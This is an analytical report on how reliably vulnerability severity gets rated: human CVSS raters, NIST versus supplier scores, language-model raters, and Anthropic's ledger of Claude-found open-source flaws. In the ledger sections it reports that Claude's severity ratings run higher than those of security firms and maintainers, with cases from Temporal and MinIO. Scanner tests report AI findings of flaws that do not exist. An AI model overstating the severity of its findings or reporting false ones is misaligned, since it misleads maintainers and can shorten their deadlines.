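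An earlier experiment on education and expertise, by Allodi and colleagues, had a somewhat different result. As Wunder and colleagues describe it, security professionals, security students and computer science students scored 30 vulnerabilities, and the researchers compared their choices with those in a public database. The computer science students were less accurate than the other two groups, and accuracy rose with work experience. The professionals and security students still gave a broad range of scores. The two studies' results are consistent if basic security training helps a good deal and further years of practice add little, because Wunder and colleagues surveyed only people who already used CVSS at work. Allodi and colleagues also left out Scope, because even the designers of CVSS had trouble identifying its correct value.

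### NIST's test of the formula

The CVSS formula might also be to blame. According to Mell and colleagues, the FIRST working group that maintains CVSS built the formula in 2014 and 2015 by labelling a set of real vulnerabilities with severity levels and hiring mathematicians to find an equation that fitted the labels. FIRST has never explained the constants, or why the version for Changed scope contains a term raised to the 15th power. Jonathan Spring, one of the report's main authors, had earlier co-written a critique arguing that the formula had no empirical or theoretical justification.

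Twelve experts from the working group compared 66 combinations of metric values, which cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in NIST's public database. A program showed each expert the combinations in pairs, and the expert judged which was more severe, or whether they were equal, and whether the gap was large. Mell and colleagues merged the 12 rankings by a voting method, then looked for the set of scores that fully matched the merged ranking and was closest to the official scores.

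The official scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. Changing one metric in the earlier example moved the score by 1.0 or 2.6 points. The choice of metric values therefore affects the score far more than any flaw in the arithmetic, at least by the maintainers' own standard.

The experts belonged to the group responsible for CVSS, and several co-authored the report. The test shows that the formula reproduces their opinions, but not that a flaw scoring 9.0 does more damage in practice than one scoring 7.0. The experts also received finished combinations of metric values, so they did not have to read a description and choose the values, which is the step on which Wunder's participants disagreed.

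### NIST's scores and the suppliers' scores

NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in every CVE record and adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. Many records arrive with a score from the supplier (the company or project responsible for the software). NIST publishes comparisons between its metric values and those of individual suppliers.

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Apache Software Foundation as of 06/02/2026* (2026) covers 40 vulnerabilities in software from Apache, a foundation that hosts hundreds of open-source projects. NIST and Apache chose the same value for a metric in 256 of 320 cases (80%), but they agreed on all eight metrics for only six of the 40 vulnerabilities. If disagreements fell at random, 80% agreement on each metric would produce complete agreement on 0.8⁸, or 17%, of the vulnerabilities, which is about seven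 in 40. Raters can therefore agree on most individual metrics and still differ on at least one metric for most vulnerabilities.

Attack Complexity and Scope caused the most disagreements, with at least 14 each. On Scope, NIST and Apache agreed for about 64% of the vulnerabilities, but they would be expected to agree on about 55% by chance, so kappa is about 0.2.

NIST's analysts gave short reasons for most of their choices, and these show that many of the disagreements were about missing information. When a record did not mention any limit on the damage, the analysts usually assumed High impact. When it did not make clear where the attacker had to be, they chose Network. Leaving Scope aside, NIST picked the more severe value in nearly nine out of ten disagreements. For Scope, the analysts chose Unchanged, which lowers the score, if nobody had identified a security boundary that the attack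 crossed.

NIST grades suppliers by how often their values match its own, and Apache's 80% match rate puts it in the middle of three grades. This grading treats NIST's values as correct. Apache's developers know their software much better than an analyst working from a short public description, so some of the mismatches are probably NIST's errors. But suppliers also have an interest in low scores, which may explain other mismatches. The comparison can't separate these explanations because no independent party examined the flaws.

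### The 12,866 similar entries

NVD scores can also appear to contradict one another. In *The Flaw Within*, a December 2023 conference paper, Zhang, Cai and colleagues grouped 124,034 NVD entries by the meaning of their descriptions. To do this, they used a language model, the type of vulnerability and key details such as whether the attacker needed a login. Scores differed within 1,574 of the groups, which contained 12,866 entries, about a tenth of the total.

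Zhang and colleagues counted every entry in a group if at least one score differed from the rest, so their total is not a count of wrong scores. A group of eight entries, which was about the average size, adds eight to the total even if only one score is different. Their grouping method was 79% accurate on a sample of 1,000 entries that they had sorted by hand.

The most striking example from Zhang and colleagues concerns three flaws in HPE Data Protector, a backup program. The entries had identical descriptions but scored 5.5, 7.5 and 9.8. The researchers read the original write-ups and found that all three scores were right because the flaws differed. One let an outsider take over the machine, another let an outsider crash the service, and the third helped somebody who already had local access. The researchers suspect that an analyst copied the first description into the other two entries.

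The consistency of scores doesn't show whether they are correct. In the groups that Zhang and colleagues examined, Privileges Required varied most often, and Scope rarely did. People who disagree widely about Scope when they work alone may well score it consistently when one organisation gives them a default. That makes the database more predictable, but the default may not be right.

### Fewer second opinions

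NIST used to give its own severity score to every CVE record it processed, even if the supplier had already provided one. It stopped doing so routinely on 15 April 2026. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. Its staff had added details to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any previous year, but still could not keep up. SiliconANGLE (2026) names AI as one key cause of the growth, although NIST did not blame it directly.

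NIST now adds details first to records that meet its priority criteria. It lists the others as "Lowest Priority" and has moved older unprocessed records out of its schedule. Anyone can email NIST to request a score for a particular record, and NIST will provide one as resources allow.

The change removes duplicated work, but it also removes a second severity rating that many users took for granted. If suppliers tend to score low and NIST tends to score high, as the Apache comparison suggests, users who rely on the database will see somewhat lower scores even though the flaws haven't changed. Researchers will also have fewer records with two independent ratings, which they now need to judge automated scoring.

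### Language models as raters

In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025) gave six general-purpose language models the descriptions from more than 31,000 CVE records and had them choose all eight metric values. They treated the published values as correct. GPT-5 was the most accurate overall, at 79%, and the other five models ranged from 66% to 77%.

The table shows GPT-5's accuracy beside that of a simple baseline that always gives the most common value. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the baseline's errors that GPT-5 avoided. It works much like kappa, with 0 for a model that does no better than the baseline.

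| Metric | GPT-5 | Most common value | Share of baseline errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| User Interaction | 89.0% | 63.3% | 70% |
| Attack Vector | 88.0% | 72.7% | 56% |
| Attack Complexity | 84.7% | 83.9% | 5% |
| Integrity | 78.1% | 37.3% | 65% |
| Scope | 76.7% | 67.8% | 27% |
| Confidentiality | 76.1% | 45.4% | 56% |
| Privileges Required | 71.6% | 49.5% | 44% |
| Availability | 68.0% | 39.7% | 47% |

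Attack Complexity is the weakest result despite having the third-highest accuracy, because a program that always answered "Low" would have done almost as well. Integrity is one of the strongest, although its accuracy is only 78%.

GPT-5's 79% is close to the 80% agreement between NIST and Apache. Because the samples differ, the similarity doesn't prove that the model scores as well as a human analyst. It does suggest that much of the remaining 21% may be the kind of disagreement humans have with one another. Even a perfect rater would miss some of the published values if those values were inconsistent.

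The pattern of errors is consistent with this. On 28.7% of records, all six models missed the published value for Availability. When Jafarikhah and colleagues trained a program to combine the six models' answers, average accuracy rose by only one percentage point. They attribute the shared errors mainly to descriptions that omit necessary facts. Wrong published values would also produce shared errors, and no human rescored the records to determine the cause.

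Any test on published records also risks measuring the models' memory. In a trial on 1,000 records, accuracy jumped when the prompt included the CVE identifier, because the models could recall the score. Jafarikhah and colleagues removed the identifiers for the main test, but a model may still recognise a well-known flaw from its description.

A triager works from a long report by somebody who may earn more if the flaw is severe. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, tested eight models on 240 such reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software where the supplier and the reporter agree on a score. The best combination of model and prompt put 49.6% of reports in the right severity band, compared with 39.2% for always answering "Medium". Feng and colleagues reached 56.3% by further training a small model, but they chose that version by its results on the same 240 reports,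 so its true accuracy is probably lower.

The models erred mostly by overestimating severity. Every combination of model and prompt overestimated at least 45% of reports, and the worst overestimated 91%. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports. This would be a serious defect at a project like curl, where nearly every confirmed vulnerability is low or medium. Half of the Huntr reports were High or Critical, which makes a model that tends to overestimate severity look more accurate.

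Overestimation is especially notable here because the Huntr labels may already be too high. Reporters help decide the labels and have a reason to argue for higher severity.

Feng and colleagues examined four reports to see why the models went wrong and found three kinds of error. The models counted damage that a report mentioned only as a possibility, treated serious damage as proof that Scope was Changed, and filled gaps in the report with the worst plausible assumption. Four reports are too few to show how common each error is.

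Models that assume the worst about missing information are not always clearly wrong. Feng and colleagues argue that raters should treat missing information as unknown, but in the Apache comparison, NIST's analysts also filled most gaps with higher severity ratings. Under FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the base score assumes "the reasonable worst case impact across different deployed environments". This assumption is about where people install a program, but a rater with a vague report can easily extend it to what the flaw does. Human and machine raters need the same explicit rule for missing information. Without one, some disagreement will remain however good the models become.

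Most of the models in the main test were old by October 2026; the best known were GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Feng and colleagues defend the choice by noting that the stronger models in their test were not clearly more accurate, but that is weak evidence about models released a year or more later. Older models sometimes chose the right values but miscalculated the score, whereas Claude Opus 5.5, with a tool for running code, calculated every score correctly in a small follow-up. Any scoring tool can avoid these errors by using ordinary software to apply the formula.

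The follow-up covered only four reports, but one of them shows how little a single "correct" score can mean. A website let users change the email address on an account without entering the password again. Four ratings of that flaw ran from Low to High:

- 8.1 from Huntr, which counted a complete takeover of the account;
- 6.1 from Claude Opus 5.5, which inferred the takeover although the reporter had not claimed it;
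- 4.2 from the same model, after Feng and colleagues had the report rewritten to separate the reporter's claims from the observed effect;
- 3.5 from the NVD.

Huntr and the NVD gave different scores for three of the four reports. The rewriting made the model less accurate when judged against Huntr's scores but more accurate when judged against the NVD's. A benchmark with one label per flaw can't distinguish a model's mistake from a reasonable choice on which experts also differ. Anthropic's public ledger of findings at least includes more than one human opinion, because it compares Claude's severity ratings with those of security firms and maintainers.

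A more useful benchmark would have several experts rate each report independently and record their reasons. Researchers could then count a model's rating as wrong only if it fell outside the range that the experts could defend. The benchmark would also need to let models mark a metric as undetermined. When Feng and colleagues allowed this, both of the newer Claude models marked Attack Vector and Privileges Required as undetermined for all three reports about code libraries, because the reports lacked information about how applications would call the flawed function. A maintainer can often supply that information in a minute, and being asked for it is more useful to them than a confident score of 9.8.

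### Severity and the likelihood of attack

A base score does not show how likely an attack is, even if everybody agrees on the score. The exploitability part of the formula measures only how easy an attack would be. Attackers also consider other things, such as how many people use the software, so they may exploit a flaw that scores 6.5 in a popular product every day and never attack one that scores 9.8 in a program with twelve users.

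FIRST tells users that CVSS measures severity and should not be used to measure risk, but many ignore this. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59% of respondents used CVSS to decide which vulnerabilities to deal with first, and 56% used it in risk assessments. Only 55% used the optional scores that adjust the base score for current conditions or for a particular organisation's systems.

These adjustments matter even more in version 4.0. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification sets the threat and environment values to the most severe option by default. An unadjusted score is therefore calculated as if the threat were active and the target important, so it will be too high for most organisations.

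NIST considers more than severity when it orders its work. It has always given priority to flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used, and its new criteria favour flaws with the potential for widespread impact. Maintainers who receive a new report usually have no history of attacks to consider, because nobody else knows about the flaw. They judge its urgency mostly from its severity and what they know about how people use their software.

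## Anthropic's public ledger of findings

Since May 2026, Anthropic has publicly tracked the flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. Its dashboard counts the findings at each stage from discovery to patch, and its ledger has an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report (Anthropic, 2026). Once Anthropic has sent a report, the entry also shows Claude's severity rating and any ratings from an outside security firm and the project's maintainers. Outsiders can therefore compare a model's ratings of newly found flaws with human ratings.

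### From candidate to patch

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the search worked in the spring. A copy of Claude ran in an isolated environment with a program and its source code. It read the code for possible flaws, ran the program to test its suspicions, and wrote a report with a proof of concept if it found something. The researchers then asked another copy whether the reported bug was "real and interesting", which filtered out bugs that would affect almost nobody.

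Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has produced, before any triage. Anthropic passes some candidates to one of six security firms. The firm tries to reproduce the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends other findings directly to the maintainers without this check.

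| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by the firms | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after a firm's review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

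Most of the May figures appear in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*. Coopersmith (2026) quoted several of them from the dashboard in a message to a security mailing list, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The two columns aren't fully comparable, because the May counts covered only Claude Mythos Preview and the November counts include other Claude models.

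Human review is the bottleneck. Between the two dates, Claude produced about 91 candidates a day and the firms reviewed about 27, so the number of unreviewed candidates grew from 21,119 to 31,590. Anthropic named its human capacity to validate findings as the limit in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), its October announcement of OSS-Scanner. By November the firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 through this route, partly because it and the firms also lacked the capacity to report more.

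Nearly two-thirds of the reports maintainers received had therefore not been through an outside firm. Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives. In May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on its programme for securing important software, said that the company sometimes sent reports directly to maintainers at their request. By November, the dashboard mentioned such requests as only one of the circumstances in which Anthropic did this.

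This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's current policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, under which every report "generally reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed". Anthropic's staff may have checked many of the direct reports, but in May the company called the 1,129 it had sent by then "unvetted". Carlini and colleagues had promised in April that Anthropic would announce in advance any relaxation of its human-review rules. Anthropic did announce OSS-Scanner, which sends unreviewed findings to projects that sign up, but direct reports already outnumbered reviewed ones in May.

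Between May and November, the share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% to 71%, while the share they had patched rose from 6% to 12%. An acknowledgement shows only that a maintainer replied, perhaps to disagree. Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure than its true positive rate, although they are slow to appear. Patches have the same weakness here as in Google's merged-patch rule, because maintainers patch ordinary bugs too.

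### What the 94.2% measures

Anthropic's true positive rate is the share of firm-reviewed findings that the firms judged real. A finding counts as valid even if somebody had already reported the bug, or if the maintainers will not fix it because it lies outside their threat model or in code that users rarely reach. Anthropic counts these findings because the firms give their verdict before the maintainers see the report, when nobody yet knows what the maintainers will decide.

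Many projects would not call such a finding a vulnerability. In curl's OSS-Scanner batch, 91% of the findings gave the maintainers something to fix, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The share of findings that count as vulnerabilities under the maintainers' rules can therefore be much lower than the 94.2% true positive rate.

The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and these were not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious. In May, Claude had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates (27%) high or critical. Of those, 1,752 had already been reviewed, a number equal to 92% of the firms' completed reviews. The rate was therefore weak evidence about the medium and low findings, which made up most of the list.

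From the counts alone, the valid share of all 37,966 candidates could be anywhere from 16% to 99%. If half of the unreviewed candidates were real, it would be 57%. The share probably depends a good deal on the type of bug. Carlini and colleagues write that all 112 bugs an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox were real, and they credit sanitizers, which catch memory errors reliably. There is no such test for a suspected flaw in a permission check, and the dashboard does not break down the true positive rate by type of bug.

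The rise from 90.8% to 94.2% also partly reflects revisions to earlier counts, not simply an improvement in Claude's accuracy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the counts for 26 August, when the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and judged 4,576 valid. By 2 November the number reviewed had risen by 1,368 and the number judged valid by 1,433. Since 1,368 new reviews can't add 1,433 valid findings, Anthropic or the firms must have changed some earlier verdicts or removed some findings from the count.

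Rejected findings fell from 432 to 367 over the same period. Even if every newly reviewed finding had been judged valid and nothing else had changed, the rate would have reached only 93.2%. At least one percentage point of the rise since August therefore came from changes to older records. Anthropic's list of changes between updates omits them.

### Duplicates, withdrawals and conflicting totals

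That list does explain another correction. Anthropic stopped counting many reported findings after discovering that they duplicated its other findings, and also stopped counting some it had withdrawn. This lowered the November totals for all reports, direct reports and acknowledged reports below those of 2 October. Anthropic does not list a fall in reports that had been through a firm, so most of the duplicates had probably gone directly to maintainers.

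On 9 November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 419 withdrawn findings and about 1,654 duplicates in the ledger, up from two duplicates in September. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, thought these numbers cast doubt on the 94.2%. It also took the jump in duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending.

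The second conclusion misreads the label "duplicate", which in the ledger means that a finding was the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic marks a finding as withdrawn if it repeats an issue that was already known. That label also covers findings Anthropic has retracted and entries it has replaced after editing the details, so the 419 withdrawals are not a count of false positives either.

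Duplicates don't lower the true positive rate, because a second report of a real bug is still valid. But they can raise the number of valid findings above the number of separate vulnerabilities. Anthropic corrected its totals for reports and acknowledgements but did not say whether the 6,009 valid findings still include duplicates.

Other people sometimes find the same vulnerabilities before Anthropic does. Garrity (2026), who writes for VulnCheck, identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

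Garrity also noticed that in November the ledger marked 217 findings as fixed, while the dashboard counted 629. The counts possibly differ because Anthropic keeps most details of a finding secret until its disclosure deadline has passed, so a flaw that the maintainers have already patched may still appear in the ledger as "disclosed". VulnCheck uses the lower number to argue that the programme has fixed very little. But VulnCheck has itself traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, about twice as many, which suggests that the lower number is too low.

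### What the hashes prove

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unpatched flaw, but readers may reasonably want proof that it did not rewrite a finding later to make Claude look better. Anthropic addresses this with hash commitments. A hash function turns a document of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second document with the same string.

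The procedure has three steps:

- Anthropic writes up the finding in a fixed format and publishes only the hash in the ledger;
- after the disclosure deadline, it publishes the document;
- anyone can compute the document's hash and check that it matches the one in the ledger.

The document contains a description of the flaw, technical details, any steps to reproduce it, Claude's severity rating, and the firm's rating if one existed by then. Anthropic therefore can't quietly lower Claude's rating after a maintainer disagrees with it. If a firm later changes its rating, the public page shows both the original and the revised value.

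A matching hash shows only that the text existed when the hash appeared in public. It doesn't show that the finding is correct or that Claude was the first to find the flaw. The commitment dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash appeared in public. According to Garrity, the ledger had received only two bulk updates by September. Someone who wants independent proof of a date needs a saved copy of the ledger.

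Anthropic can also withdraw a finding after publishing it, as it did in August with a report on the storage program MinIO. Anthropic's page for that finding, *ANT-2026-BRQZSDGZ · minio/minio* (2026), still has the hash but no longer has the document, so only people who saved the document earlier can check it.

### Claude's ratings and the firms' ratings

In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that professional contractors had reviewed 198 of Claude's vulnerability reports. The contractors gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

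The dashboard compares Claude's ratings with those of outside firms for 1,868 findings in the ledger that the firms have reviewed. The ratings match exactly for 88.0% of these findings and are within one level of each other for 97.9%. Chance alone would produce about 46% exact agreement, so kappa is about 0.78. The last column of the table shows how often the firms kept Claude's rating.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Rating upheld |
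|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical (302) | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 56% |
| High (1,128) | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 96% |
| Medium (404) | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 91% |
| Low (34) | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 79% |

The overall figure is high mainly because Claude rated most of these findings high severity and the firms nearly always agreed. They upheld only 56% of the critical ratings, which matter most to a maintainer deciding what to fix first. Claude gave the higher rating in 169 of the 225 disagreements. Of the 189 findings that the firms considered critical, Claude had also rated 170 critical. A maintainer who started with Claude's critical findings would therefore miss few critical flaws but would also examine many lesser ones.

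Even these results probably overstate the agreement, because of how findings get into the comparison. In May, Anthropic reported that reviewers had judged 1,587 of Claude's high and critical findings valid but had confirmed only 1,094 as high or critical, so they must have rated the other 493 medium or low. The November table covers a longer period but contains only 57 such downgrades. Unless somebody later changed the ratings, most of the 493 are missing from it.

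This is probably because the table includes only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports the serious ones first. When a firm lowers a finding from high to medium, Anthropic has less reason to report it soon, and the disagreement doesn't appear in the table until Anthropic plans to report the finding. This selection had less effect in the May sample, where exact agreement was at most 69% for valid findings that Claude had rated high or critical.

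Claude's ratings may also have influenced the firms. Anthropic's description of triage mentions no step that hides them, and a reviewer who sees "high" on a report may accept it unless something is clearly wrong. The 88% agreement is surprisingly high given how inconsistently people rate on their own. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 43% of repeated ratings changed severity band, although the issues were unusually contentious. A blind test, in which firms rate a random set of findings without seeing Claude's ratings, would show how much of the agreement is independent.

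Anthropic acknowledges that Claude tends to rate findings as more severe than the firms do. It attributes this to many projects having their own severity rules, which the firms take into account but Claude can't see when it rates a finding. This is plausible, and it suggests that some of the overrating is avoidable. Projects such as curl and the Linux kernel publish their rules, so a program could give them to the model before it chooses a rating.

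### Claude's ratings and the maintainers' ratings

Maintainers disagree with Claude much more often than the firms do. Echo, a company that sells software supply-chain security, compared Claude's ratings with later assessments for the 27 findings that had CVE records among the 88 advisories published by May. The later assessments came from maintainers and independent CVSS scoring. Help Net Security reports the totals:

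| Severity | Claude | Later assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The ratings differed for 14 of the 27 flaws. Claude had rated 13 of them too high and one, a flaw in the command-line data-processing tool jq, too low. Maintainers upheld only one of its eight critical ratings. Because the sample is so small, the true share of critical ratings that maintainers would uphold could be anything from under 1% to about 53%.

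Garrity found the same tendency in September, when the ledger contained more findings with a maintainer's rating. Claude had rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The maintainers must therefore have lowered at least 40% of the findings from high or critical to medium or low, so the two ratings can have matched exactly for at most 60%.

#### Temporal

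Temporal Server runs long jobs with many steps and separates different users' jobs into namespaces. Claude found that someone in one namespace could interfere with jobs in another, and rated the flaw critical. Temporal's developers scored its severity 2.3 out of 10, which is Low.

According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail*, an attacker needs an account with write access to a namespace on the same cluster and must know or guess the identifiers of the victim's jobs. The attack also works only if the operator has given the server's internal components access across namespaces. Temporal's developers judged that the attacker could not read data and could do only limited damage to the jobs.

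These judgments can change a CVSS 3.1 score by more than five points. If a rater assumes that an attacker with an ordinary account can easily cross a security boundary and cause a total loss of integrity and availability, the score is 9.6 (Critical). With the closest equivalents of the developers' choices, it is 4.2 (Medium). The developers used CVSS 4.0, which gave 2.3 (Low), so the choice of version can also change the severity band.

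Anthropic's *ANT-2026-DJBBBBPE · temporalio/temporal* (2026) shows that Claude found this flaw by reading the code, and that nobody had reproduced it when Anthropic sent the report. Claude described the privileged internal component, so it had understood the relevant code, but it could not learn from the code how many operators use that configuration or how hard the job identifiers are to guess. A rating above Low is also defensible, because the flaw affected Temporal's own cloud service, where one customer might have interfered with another's jobs.

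The developers had not lowered the rating in response to Claude's report. The CVE record appeared on 1 April, and Anthropic did not send its report until 8 May. Claude had found the flaw in March, when it may still have been unknown, but the bug was already known by the time Anthropic reported it. Anthropic still lists the CVE record among those assigned to findings from its programme.

#### MinIO

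Organisations use MinIO to store large numbers of files, often across a cluster of machines. Claude found that a request between those machines could read files outside the storage area. Anthropic later withdrew the finding, but Vulners, a search engine for vulnerabilities, has a copy of the earlier ratings. Claude rated the finding critical, the security firm rated it high and the maintainer rated it medium.

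The attacker must already hold the cluster's root credential, which gives full control of the storage system. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42600* (2026), single-machine installations are not affected. The attacker can read files but not change them. NVD's *CVE-2026-42600 Detail* gives a score of 6.9 (Medium) under CVSS 4.0, and GitLab also lists 4.9 (Medium) under version 3.1.

Even if Claude overlooked the credential, that would not fully explain its rating. If anyone on the network could read the files without logging in, the version 3.1 formula would still give only 7.5, which is High. A flaw that affects only confidentiality can't reach Critical in that version, so Claude must have counted some further damage or used another scale. Further damage is possible, because the files can include encryption keys, and in some installations the attacker can read almost anything on the host machine.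 The flaw's severity depends on how each operator has installed MinIO, which can't be determined from the source code.

### Why the two comparisons differ

The firms' 88% agreement and Echo's 13 matches out of 27 can both be correct. Echo's sample had a larger share of critical ratings, the ones Claude most often gets wrong, but this explains only a small part of the difference. If the later assessors had upheld each kind of rating as often as the firms did, Echo would have found about 22 matches.

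Most of the rest probably comes from who made the second assessment. A security firm sees Claude's report, the source code and whatever the project has published. Maintainers also know how people install the program, which features almost nobody uses and what access an attacker would need beforehand. They may also prefer a lower rating for their own software, so Claude's rating is not always wrong when they disagree with it.

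The MinIO and Temporal findings show how the choice of assessor changes the result. Claude rated the MinIO flaw one level higher than the firms did, but two levels higher than the maintainer did. Claude rated the Temporal flaw three levels higher than the developers did, but the firms' table doesn't include it because no firm rated it.

Echo's sample was not random either. It contained only flaws that had a CVE record by May, so it favoured those that maintainers had dealt with quickly or, like the Temporal flaw, had already published. Its exact percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for the whole ledger. The evidence that Claude's ratings were too high on balance is much stronger, because the firms' table and Garrity's larger sample of maintainer ratings show the same tendency.

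The assessors may also have meant different things by the same severity label. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) says they may not all have used the same method. Garrity also objects that Anthropic publishes the labels without the CVSS metric values behind them, so outsiders cannot see whether Claude misjudged the access an attacker needs, the difficulty of the attack or the damage.

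Anthropic's glossary strengthens this objection because it defines severity as the assessor's "rating of impact". A rater using CVSS would lower the MinIO rating because the attacker needs a root credential, but a rater who followed the glossary literally would not. If Anthropic published the metric values, or even one sentence of reasons for each rating, outsiders could tell this kind of disagreement from a mistake. Publishing them would take little extra work for Claude's ratings, which a program already records for every finding.

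### Severity and disclosure deadlines

Under its policy, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating when the two disagree. One exception is when it has credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, in which case it aims to disclose the flaw within seven days, whatever the maintainer's rating.

*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time Anthropic waits before publishing a flaw and makes it depend on severity. The wait has been 90 days for all flaws. For reports Anthropic sends from 1 January 2027, it will be 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. Maintainers can ask for 14 more days if they are making progress on a fix. After a patch appears, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days instead of 45 before it publishes full technical details.

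Anthropic argues that the old deadline assumed people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. It now sees others finding the same bugs more often, which is consistent with the 18 early patches that Garrity counted. The company has not always kept to the old deadline. In November it acknowledged that it had not yet published some high and critical flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

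The new deadlines do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS-Scanner. This exception is sensible because a maintainer should not face a 30-day deadline over a rating nobody has checked. Anthropic also says it will agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings, and will include a patch or other mitigation where possible.

For other findings, an inflated severity rating could shorten maintainers' deadline from 45 days to 30. They can avoid this by replying with a lower rating, which Anthropic will usually accept. But by 2 November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of the 5,087 reports. If they don't reply to a report sent under the new rules, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days and will publish when the deadline expires. That deadline will depend on the severity that Claude or a security firm chose, unless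 the maintainers have already rated the flaw.

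## Tests of automated verification

Few open-source projects could hire security firms to check reports, as Anthropic does, but software can do part of the checking. A language model can read a report alongside the source code and judge whether the claim is true, or a system can run the program and look for the failure the report describes.

### Judging by reading

A model that reads a report starts from the reporter's account of which function supposedly fails and why. If the reporter missed a check in another file that makes the code safe, the model may well miss it too. The risk is greater when the same model wrote the report, because it is likely to repeat its own mistake. Still, reading takes little compute, needs no working copy of the program and covers flaws that cause no visible failure.

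Models can also misread code without a report to mislead them. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026), five configurations of Anthropic's Claude each scanned ten small JavaScript applications five times. In one application, a function that appears to query a database only prints the query and returns an empty list. All 25 runs reported that an attacker could insert database commands there, although the application had no database. In another application, all 25 runs reported the same kind of flaw, and that one was probably real. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that a finding is true.

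Most of the other disputed findings were much less consistent. Tal and colleagues work for Snyk, which sells a conventional code scanner, and used that scanner's 44 findings as their reference. With each configuration counted separately, Claude reported 158 findings that matched the reference, and 134 (85%) appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 findings that did not match, only 22 (14%) appeared in all five runs and 80 (50%) in just one. A maintainer who scanned the same code twice could get two rather different lists.

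The contrast is probably smaller than it appears from these numbers. A finding only had to name the right type of flaw to match the reference, but two unmatched findings counted as the same only if they also gave the same file and line. A model that reported one problem on line 40 in one run and line 41 in another therefore added two unstable findings to the total. The reference is also circular, as Tal and colleagues acknowledge, because a real flaw that Snyk's scanner missed counts as unmatched. Results also varied considerably between configurations. Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting produced five unmatched findings, all of which appeared in more than one run, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the same setting produced 60, of which 37 appeared in only one.

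*The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports similar variation in a scanner that draws on past security patches. Ten identical runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini each produced between 125 and 147 suspected bugs. Of the 243 distinct bugs suspected across all ten runs, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. On average, three runs found 76% of the total. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results across three identical runs. Repeating a scan finds more suspected bugs and shows which are least stable, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time, like the imaginary database.

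### Judging by running

Running the program produces evidence that doesn't depend on the reporter's argument. If the program fails as described, the failure is real in that setup, but the test harness may be faulty or the crash harmless. The same is true of the reproducers that bounty programmes demand.

A tool can also report a false vulnerability after checking it with a proof of concept that the tool itself generated. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, built a tool that looks for new variants of known flaws and generates a proof of concept to check each one before reporting it. In a test on 20 projects, the tool reported 31 candidates, of which 24 were real and seven were false despite passing the check.

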